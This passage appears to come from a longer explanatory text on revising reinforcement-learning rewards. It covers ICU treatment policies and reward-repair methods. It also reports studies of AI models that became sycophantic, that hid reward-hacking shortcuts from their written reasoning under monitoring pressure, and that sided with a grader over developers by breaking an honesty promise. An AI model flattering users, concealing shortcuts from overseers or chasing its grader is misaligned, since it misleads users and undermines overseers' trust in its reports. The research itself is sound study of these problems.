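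Some invented numbers show how two harmless-looking changes can combine badly. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
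| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The frank answer wins after either change alone, but the flattering answer wins after both.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it hadn't asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' subjective impressions because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

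The user trial was a poor check on this change. OpenAI says that such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become part of the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were more independent of the reward.

OpenAI published its account a week after the release and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The account doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so we can't tell how much they contributed. The company promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to add evaluations for sycophancy.

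### Training on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as tailoring a program to the tests. An obvious way to revise the reward function is to penalise the model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google studied the effects of training on written reasoning as part of its safety work on the model Gemini 4 Argon, the subject of Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

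To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Tracking only the words in the reasoning would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model was giving up shortcuts.

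That last figure is a share of the shortcuts, not of all the model's solutions. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the 26% increase in signs means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 by the end and mentioned about 80. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates even the decline in shortcuts that the model mentioned.

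The vocabulary was misleading because a model penalized for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can either stop taking them or stop mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 10, an honest attempt earns 4 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 8. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 2, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 10, and would even if the penalty were larger.

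Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the start, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning had caused it to stop mentioning them in the first run. This evidence is limited in strength and scope because the first run was small and did not contribute to any product. The figures also depend on recognising shortcuts from the solutions, which is harder than searching the reasoning for words. Still, the results give designers a good reason to keep at least one source of evidence out of the reward, so that training doesn't teach the model to change it.

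### Models that side with the grader

GT Sophy found gaps in its penalties by trial and error, and nothing it observed described the reward function. A language model may have read about graders, and its task may contain clues about how a grader will score its output. It could therefore learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to follow the grader.

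Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In these, the grader preferred one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite.
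2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The researchers planted the beliefs through training because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or realise that it was taking a test. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had nothing to imitate. The conflict between the two authorities matters because, in early trials with only one authority, models often assumed that the others wanted the same thing, so following the grader could have been an attempt to help users.

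If R is how often a model shows some behaviour, the measure is:

gap = R(grader wants it, the other authority doesn't) − R(the other authority wants it, the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted the two rates to log-odds so that behaviours that were already very common or very rare could still show a change. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority for each.

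They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The results, from about 300 attempts per condition, were:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
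| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents about task completion didn't make it dishonest. It became honest after it saw documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded for.

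The trend also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more on average, although the strength of the trend varied by set. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. Training a different model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

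All the o3 versions came from a single training run without safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. Most of the tests involved coding, where reward-seeking is probably strongest. Some models didn't reliably recall the planted beliefs, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents made one authority more persuasive than another.

The study didn't test repeated revisions of a grader, but it suggests how they could only appear to work. Suppose a physician penalises stock disclaimers and the model stops writing them. The model may have learned to give advice that suits the patient, or only that this grader penalises disclaimers. Both would earn the same score, and they would lead to different answers only where the grader is wrong or the model predicts that its answer won't be graded. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more training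 cases may not remove reward-seeking, because training has nothing to penalise when a model predicts the grader correctly.

It isn't known whether each revision strengthens the habit. In the o3 results, it grew with more training under rewards in general, and a team that revises its rubric five times usually also trains more. A separate judge can reveal whether the model is exploiting one grader's mistakes, but the model may try to please that judge too. Reading the model's reasoning would catch only some cases. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

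## Testing a revised reward on hospital records

A hospital can't test a retrained treatment policy by letting it treat patients to see who survives, the way a team that revises a rubric can retrain its language model and read the new answers. Researchers therefore usually train treatment policies by offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from existing records. They then use records to estimate how well the policy would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation because the records come from a different policy, the clinicians' own.

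### Counting some patients more than others

The basic method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to a patient if the new policy would have been more likely than the clinicians to choose the treatment the patient received.

Suppose clinicians raise the ventilator pressure for 20% of patients in a certain condition and leave it alone for the other 80%. A new policy would do the reverse. The records contain two such patients:

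| | Treatment | Clinicians' probability | Policy's probability | Weight | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient 1 | Pressure unchanged | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Died (0) |
| Patient 2 | Pressure raised | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | Survived (1) |

Each weight is the policy's probability divided by the clinicians'. The simplest estimate multiplies each outcome by its weight and averages the results, which gives (0.25 × 0 + 4 × 1) / 2 = 2, or a survival rate of 200%. These errors cancel out over many samples, but a single small sample can give an impossible result. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead, which gives 4 / 4.25, or 94%. This rate is possible, but it depends almost entirely on Patient 2.

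Real treatment involves many decisions, so the weight for a whole stay is a product:

w = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × …

Here π is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action in the recorded state, and b is the clinicians' probability, which researchers also have to estimate. These products vary enormously, which Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, attribute mainly to long stays and large differences between the two policies. If a policy always picks a single action, one disagreement with the clinicians reduces a patient's weight to zero. If clinicians chose the same action as the policy 90% of the time, independently each hour, only about one patient in 2,000 would have a nonzero weight after 72 hours.

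### Treatments that clinicians rarely choose

If clinicians give a treatment to one patient in 1,000, a database of 1,000 similar patients will contain about one example, and whether that person lived will largely determine the estimate. If they never give it, the records contain no evidence about it. In *IntelliLung*, a European project on ventilation, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 26,880 possible combinations of six ventilator settings, of which only 1,870 occurred in more than 1.25 million hours of records. They barred one version of their agent from choosing combinations that did not occur in the records.

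Some methods avoid the unstable products by training a model to predict future reward. The model gives an estimate even for treatments it has hardly seen, but that estimate may be little more than a guess. Yousuf and colleagues estimated the clinicians' value at −8.83 and those of three trained policies at −6.90, −5.42 and −3.02, where higher is better. The policy with the best estimate also departed most from the recorded treatments. They acknowledge that their method can overestimate the value of such policies, and they thought clinicians would be most likely to accept the policy with the smallest gain.

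More records wouldn't fix everything, because clinicians also act on things that nobody enters in a database. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) points this out for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If doctors give a drug mostly to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, the drug will seem harmful. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a related problem with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors may stop them because a patient has recovered, but they often stop them because the patient is dying and has moved to comfort care, and the records don't label which reason applied.

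The estimate also depends on the reward. Yu and Huang trained sepsis policies on seven reward functions built from different clinical measurements. The policies' estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians, so the choice of reward decided whether the agent looked better or worse than the doctors. They derived these percentages from the relationship between estimated value and death in past records, which assumes that the relationship would still hold under a new policy.

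### One reward in six weightings

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) designed a check that accounts for this dependence. They used records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions of covid-19 patients in the Netherlands. The average stay was 12.8 days. Each hour, the agent chose the percentage of oxygen in the ventilator's gas and the PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. Too little of either can leave the body short of oxygen, but too much PEEP can reduce the heart's output, and too much oxygen is toxic. Doctors have not agreed on the best values.

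The reward had two parts. An intermediate reward tracked changes in gas exchange, meaning how well oxygen entered the blood and how much of each breath failed to remove carbon dioxide. A final reward combined survival, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. The team wanted to include quality of life but had too little information from after patients left the hospital, so it used length of stay as a substitute.

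Nobody knew how much weight the final reward should have relative to the intermediate one, so the researchers trained agents with six weighting factors (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8). They then scored each promising policy under the five weightings it had not trained on, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation.

Here is how that could expose a fragile policy. Suppose policy X beats the clinicians by 3 points on gas exchange but does 4 points worse on final outcomes, while policy Y is 1 point better on both. If the weight applies to the final outcomes, their total advantages are:

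| Weight on final outcomes | Policy X | Policy Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | 3 |
| 4 | −13 | 5 |
| 8 | −29 | 9 |

A team that trained and tested only with a weight of 0.25 would choose X. Cross-evaluation would reject it.

Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, one with a safety limit on its advice. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good under their own reward, but 44% of those failed under the other weightings, leaving 9,635. A designer who stopped after the first test would have had a large chance of picking a policy that looked good only under one guess about the weights.

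Passing all six tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the estimates were exact, any policy that beat the clinicians at weights of both 0.25 and 8 would also beat them at every weight in between, because the total changes linearly with the weight. A policy could pass while making gas exchange slightly worse, if its final outcomes were good enough. The tests also share any hidden bias, because they all use the same measurements and patients. When researchers score 138,240 policies on so few admissions, some will look good by luck.

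A policy can also fail the check without being flawed. If physicians agreed that final outcomes should count eight times as much, a policy that did badly at 0.25 might be the right one. The check is most useful when the experts can't agree on a weighting, provided that each part of the reward is worth pursuing by itself.

The researchers also looked at what the surviving policies recommended. One model had passed every numerical test but consistently gave low values to PEEP of 10–14 with 80–100% oxygen. They thought this bias could rule it out for clinical use. The values may have been low because the setting was given to very sick patients, who had poor outcomes, though the paper doesn't establish the cause. Physicians found the problem by inspecting plots of the model's values, which takes them far longer than reading a score.

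### The model's opinion of its own advice

To compare a policy with physicians patient by patient, Roggeveen and colleagues introduced delta-Q:

delta-Q = Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, physician's action)

Q(s, a) is the model's forecast of the total future reward if a patient in state s receives treatment a and then the best treatment according to the model. If the forecast is 12 for the policy's setting and 9 for the physician's, the difference, delta-Q, is 3.

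A positive delta-Q can't prove that the policy's choice is better than the physician's, because the same model's forecasts are used both to choose the action and to evaluate it. An unrestricted policy always picks the action with the highest forecast, so its delta-Q can never be negative. Suppose three settings are equally good, with a true value of 10, but the model's forecasts are 9, 10 and 12. The policy picks the third. If the physician picked the first, delta-Q is 3 (12 minus 9), but the real advantage is zero. Such errors are most likely for rarely used settings, because the model was trained on few outcomes for them.

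Scoring an expert's recording under the agent's reward is a fairer test than Delta-Q, because it adds up rewards the expert actually earned. Delta-Q uses forecasts for both the expert and the agent, and an error in the reward affects both forecasts.

Physicians can still use delta-Q to decide what to examine. In this study, delta-Q was largest at low PEEP and low oxygen, which the researchers took to have the most room for improvement. They also suggest alerting a physician when a patient's delta-Q suddenly changes. The physician would then re-examine the patient without assuming that the model was right.

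### Limiting how far advice can depart from current settings

The safety limit restricts the finished policy without changing the reward. Roggeveen and colleagues divided PEEP and oxygen into bands and arranged them in a grid. The policy may recommend only a cell next to the patient's current one, including diagonally. For example, if a patient is at PEEP 6–10 with 40–60% oxygen, it can't recommend PEEP above 14 with 80–100% oxygen. It may recommend stopping ventilation only from certain cells, but it may recommend anything for patients who aren't on a ventilator.

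The limit prevents abrupt changes that could harm an unstable patient. But a patient who suddenly gets worse may need a large change. The physician can then make a better choice than the policy is allowed to, and Delta-Q can be negative. The limit also applies to each step separately, so treatment can still move far from where it began. With four bands for each setting and a decision every hour, a physician who followed the advice could go from the lowest band to the highest in three hours.

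### Clinicians as the benchmark

A hospital record shows which treatment a patient received and what happened next, but not what would have happened under another treatment. It therefore doesn't measure how good the physician's choice was, the way a lap time measures a racing driver's performance. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares policies by how often they agree with clinicians, among other measures. Agreement can't show that a policy improves on clinicians, because a policy that agreed every time would choose the same treatments they did.

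Clinicians also disagree with one another. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines when doctors add vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, to the standard one. In three sets of American records, doctors gave it to 47%, 20% and 24% of patients. Differences between the patients may explain part of this variation, but the "clinician policy" in such studies is an average over doctors who follow different rules.

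The agent's reward combined survival with blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and the dose of the first drug. The agent recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The agent's rule scored better than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling, and patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

In one check for hidden differences between patients, the researchers tested whether following the rule also appeared to affect whether patients died in odd- or even-numbered time blocks, which it shouldn't. Such checks can expose some biases but can't rule out all of them. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study for critical-care doctors, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, so the study's result is still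 a good reason to test it in a trial. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, told CHEST Physician that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

### Inferring the reward from what clinicians did

If physicians can't state the right weights, it might be possible to infer them from the physicians' decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the recorded decisions would be close to optimal. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied this method to decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. Hospital clinicians had helped define seven reward components, and the algorithm inferred the weight of each from the records.

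A policy trained on the inferred weights matched the doctors' combined decisions 53.9% of the time. The inferred weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, yet a policy trained with all seven weights equal matched the decisions 53.5% of the time. Policies trained on three sets of random weights matched them only 14% to 24% of the time, so the records can rule out some rewards. But the inferred weights fit the records barely better than equal weights, which makes it risky to read them as the doctors' priorities. Yu and colleagues interpret the largest weight as a concern to avoid extra hours on the ventilator, although the formula they print adds reward for those hours instead of subtracting it, which may be a misprint.

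The method also assumes that the clinicians' decisions were nearly optimal. If doctors routinely give too much fluid, a reward that explains their behaviour will favour too much fluid. On sedative doses, the inferred policy matched doctors' decisions 44.5% of the time for patients who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt, and 63.4% of the time for patients who needed a breathing tube more than once. It therefore matched them more often where treatment had gone less well, though those patients may also have been sicker.

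In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid copying mistakes. They use clinical criteria to identify decisions with clear, immediate bad effects. They then train good, middling and bad policies and infer a reward from the differences between them. Experts find it easier to agree that a decision was bad than to identify the best one. For sepsis, the method reduced estimated mortality by 19.6% compared with the best alternative, but that estimate again comes from records.

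In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade each patient's course from the discharge summary, then trained a reward to rank the better courses higher. This method doesn't assume that the doctors acted optimally. Three clinicians independently graded 150 summaries as a check. The resulting policies were associated with faster recovery from shock and about the same mortality as policies trained on outcomes alone. However, a good course may reflect a healthier patient as well as better treatment.

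### When clinicians changed the reward

The AI Clinician, first published in 2018, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues asked expert clinicians to help define four dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure. The researchers then retrained the agent with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, having chosen the size of the penalty by trial and error.

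Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The original agent would have done so at 20,079 and the revised agent at 18,929. The revised agent's total is 12% lower than the clinicians' but only about 6% lower than the original agent's, so the original agent already had about half of the advantage over clinicians.

The agent's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. As Festor and colleagues say, some drop was inevitable because the new reward subtracts points for the same behaviour. The figures are also hard to believe as forecasts. If survival still earned 100 points and death lost 100, as in the original system, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived.

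One of the four dangers was giving no vasopressors and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. After retraining, the agent recommended more low doses of vasopressors. It may have learned to treat low blood pressure, or only to avoid the penalty, since any dose above zero does that, even one too small to help. The count of dangerous decisions can't show which it learned, because it uses the same definitions as the penalty.

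The definitions may also penalise good care. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated in 53.7% of the recorded cases, more often when the patient was otherwise fairly well. Some of the sicker patients who went untreated were probably receiving end-of-life care, although the researchers had tried to exclude such patients.

Yousuf and colleagues on the IntelliLung team made a larger change. They argue that survival is a poor measure of ventilation because it depends heavily on the underlying disease. With clinicians, they chose to reward ventilator-free days, the days in roughly the first month that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. They also rewarded keeping seven measurements, such as blood acidity and heart rate, within safe ranges.

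The agent earns up to 1 point an hour when a patient's measurements are in safe ranges, which by itself would encourage it to keep a stable patient on the ventilator. The team therefore subtracts 1 point every hour, so even perfect measurements earn no net reward while the patient stays on the machine. This avoids the mistake that many participants made in Hungry Thirsty, where the agent could collect reward forever by standing at the water.

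The reward for ventilator-free days may bring the mistake back. The team gives it every hour, so the total can rise with longer ventilation before it falls. The team argues that this won't encourage longer ventilation because the hourly amount falls to zero as ventilation approaches the full month. But over a 30-day month, one day of ventilation yields 24 hourly rewards at 29/30 of the maximum, or 23.2 in total, while 15 days yield 360 at half the maximum, or 180. Even with the team's hourly discount factor of 0.99, eight days yield about three times as much as one. Penalties for unsafe measurements offset this for many patients, but not for a perfectly stable patient, who may be the most ready to come off the ventilator.

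In practice, the agent's forecasts were lower for longer periods of ventilation (correlation −0.33), so the problem doesn't seem to have dominated. The forecasts also rose with the share of measurements in their safe ranges (correlation 0.37). When the team combined the safe ranges with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, that correlation was only 0.04, presumably because the final reward was so much larger than the hourly ones. The agent's forecasts now reflect more of what the clinicians asked for, but these results don't show that its advice would help patients.

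*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds measures of lung strain and illness severity to a reward based on survival, and tests the policy on a simulated patient, called a digital twin. The policy can choose treatments freely in the simulation, but the results depend on how accurately the simulated patient responds to treatments that are rare in the records.

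### From records to the bedside

Researchers can begin testing a policy on current patients in shadow mode, where the system logs its advice while clinicians decide as usual. The AI Clinician's developers first did this with batches of patient data, which they showed to off-duty doctors, according to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah. They then planned to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry for that second study, lists a target of 64 participants and a completion date of June 2023, but gives the study's status as unknown.

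IntelliLung began a prospective study of a planned 530 patients in May 2025, according to *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit* on Clinical Trials Finder. The study's main measure is the share of time during which the staff's ventilator settings match the system's advice, and the last patient visit is due in December 2027. Both studies are observational, so neither randomly assigns patients to treatment with or without the advice. High agreement in the IntelliLung study would suggest that clinicians find the advice reasonable, but a randomised trial is needed to find out whether the revised reward improves care.

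## Learning the correction from expert feedback

Festor's clinicians said which decisions were dangerous, but the researchers still had to write the penalty and find its size by trial and error. Other researchers have tried to automate that step, so that experts only judge behaviour and an algorithm works out how to change the reward. Soft-TAC adjusts the weights of reward components the designer has already written. Several other methods can also correct for something the designer forgot.

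### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer intended. Designers choose a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of their intent only in those situations. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider lava, so the reward contains no sensible value for it, and the robot may drive into it.

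Their model assumes that designers usually write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the return, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(intended reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intended reward) × P(intended reward)

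Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with three cells of dirt and one with three cells of grass. The designer could have written a reward that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she wrote the first. Here are three possible intentions, equally likely beforehand, with β at 1:

| Intended reward per cell (dirt, grass, lava) | Return on dirt | Return on grass | Chance of writing the dirt reward | Probability afterwards |
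| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1, −2, 0 | −3 | −6 | 95% | 49% |
| −1, −2, −100 | −3 | −6 | 95% | 49% |
| −2, −1, 0 | −6 | −3 | 5% | 2% |

The designer almost certainly prefers dirt to grass. But her choice gives no information about lava, because the first two rewards produce the same behaviour on a map without lava. If β were 0.1, the robot would treat her choice as weaker evidence, and the probability that she prefers grass would be 27%.

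Suppose a new map has a shortcut of two dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour of six dirt cells. If the written reward is (−1, −2, 0), a robot that takes it literally scores the shortcut at −2 and the detour at −6, so it drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot judge each route by whichever plausible reward scores it lowest. The shortcut then scores −102 and the detour −12, so the robot takes the detour.

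In their simulated grids, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did well when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. This hurt the literal robot because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the cautious one because the intended reward was harder to infer from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

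A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good, such as a pot of gold. The method needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the intended reward.

The assumption about designers causes fewer problems with lava than with ordinary mistakes, such as those people made in Hungry Thirsty. If P25 had trained an agent with the food far away, inverse reward design would treat the endless drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors like this. They tested it on rewards they had picked themselves or drawn at random, so the experiments don't show how well it handles the mistakes people make.

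### Showing the designer where the reward fails

Acting cautiously doesn't correct the reward, so someone still has to find the fault. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same probabilities to choose which situation the designer should look at next. In the lava example, another map of dirt and grass would teach the robot very little, but a map with lava would distinguish between the two rewards tied at 49%, because the designer would see the robot's planned route and either accept it or add a penalty.

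Their algorithm picks the situation that should reduce the uncertainty most. The designer watches what the robot would do there and revises the reward, and the algorithm updates its probabilities and picks again. The designer can write a single reward that covers every situation so far, or one for the new situation alone. The second option draws on *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines rewards written for separate environments and reports that this makes the designer's job easier.

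Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, tried the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. They revised the reward over four rounds, using situations the algorithm chose. For comparison, they also revised it using situations picked at random and using the most crowded situations. He and Dragan then ran seven automatic tests to count violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. The rewards that experts wrote with the algorithm's help led to the fewest violations.

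Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the robot's car crashed on a road with only two other cars. In several of the situations that experts rated worst, the car passed all seven tests, sometimes by narrowly missing another vehicle. A search for failed tests, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would have overlooked those situations.

The method needs a lot of computation because the algorithm must find the best behaviour for every candidate reward in every candidate situation. With 100 of each, it must solve 10,000 planning problems per round. A fast planner can do this for a simple car, but nobody could train 10,000 versions of GT Sophy at ten days each. He and Dragan leave combining the method with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

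### Marking bad behaviour and saying why

Experts may find it easier to point at a fault than to rewrite the reward. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, built a method called ITERS around this idea. It works in rounds:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on the current reward.
2. The user watches the ten trajectories that score highest under that reward.
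3. The user marks where any bad behaviour starts and ends, and explains the mark by choosing a feature of the state, choosing an action or writing a simple rule.
4. A program generates 10,000 similar examples. It keeps whatever the explanation identified as important and randomises the rest.
5. A neural network learns from these examples to predict how often the user has marked a given stretch of behaviour.
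6. The agent resumes training with the network's prediction as a penalty.

The reward at each step becomes:

new reward = original reward − λ × predicted number of marks

The paper prints the term with a plus sign but describes it as a penalty. The network takes the last few steps together as input, so it can penalise a pattern such as repeated swerving. Repeated marks increase the penalty. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by contrast, the user chooses between reward functions built from known components, so the chosen reward cannot include an objective that nobody listed.

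Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, with a program playing the user:

| Task | What the original reward left out | What the simulated user marked | Best λ | Average number of marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing a 5-by-5 grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Highway driving | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123.33 |
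| Managing stock | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4.34 |

On the grid, moving forward gave a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gave only +1, so the original agent turned on the spot forever. With the best λ, ITERS agents performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. On the highway, overall scores hardly differed, so the evaluation compared lane changes. Driving needed far more feedback marks than the other tasks because a car can swerve in many ways.

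The designer still has to choose λ. On the highway, values of 0.5 and 1 failed to reduce lane changes within 50 rounds. On the grid, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because the agent lost reward whatever it did. The researchers could see which value worked best because they knew the intended reward, but a real user would have to judge by watching the agent.

The small numbers of marks also make ITERS look a little better than it is. Someone who can write "more than five orders in a week" could give that rule to the reward designer, who could turn it into a penalty directly. ITERS adds more in the highway task, where the simulated user identified only the car's sideways position as important and the network had to learn the pattern. But an incomplete explanation could do a lot of damage there. If a driver marks some pointless swerving and identifies only sideways position, the program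 will randomise the positions of the other cars, and the network may learn to penalise even swerves that avoid a crash.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask less of the expert, who only has to say which of two trajectories is better. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the whole hand-written reward and adds a learned correction g:

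repaired reward = written reward + g(state, action, next state)

In each round, an agent trains on the repaired reward, with g set to zero in the first round. The expert compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which might be an older controller or an imitation of a few demonstrations. A neural network then learns g from all the comparisons so far. The reference policy doesn't have to be very good, as long as it behaves differently enough to expose what is wrong with the agent.

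Many corrections could fit the same comparisons, so the researchers train the network to minimise a sum of three terms:

- how badly the repaired reward predicts the expert's choices, measured with cross-entropy;
- λ₁ × the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², over pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly;
- λ₂ × the average of g(better trajectory)², over pairs that it ranked wrongly.

g(τ) is the total discounted correction along a trajectory. The second term discourages changes where the written reward was already right. The third favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising the reward of the better one. The weights on both terms shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually outweigh both terms.

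Some invented numbers for a racing car at a corner show why the third term matters:

| Way of taking the corner | Written reward | True value, case 1 | True value, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting across the grass | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking late | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Reference policy's cautious line | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Braking early for a faster exit | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The first agent cuts across the grass, and the expert prefers the cautious line. If the correction lowers the reward for cutting across to below 5, the next agent brakes late, which is the best choice in case 1, so a single comparison has corrected the reward. If the correction instead raises the reward for the cautious line above 10, the next agent copies the reference.

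In case 2, the method gets stuck. The expert prefers late braking to the cautious line, and the reward already ranks them that way, so nothing leads the agent to try braking early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give similar examples of both outcomes.

### What the theory guarantees

The main guarantee is that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The agent's policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so the reference policy can't score higher under that reward. The repaired reward also agrees with the expert on every pair of trajectories from the two policies. The agent must therefore do at least as well as the reference by the expert's standard. The guarantee requires an unchanged policy because the expert compared trajectories from the previous round.

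The theorem requires error-free judgements, comparisons that cover everything either policy might do, and a correction that fits all the comparisons. The expert must also judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. The experiments used noisy judgements based on total reward, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will converge, or that it will be good if the reference is poor.

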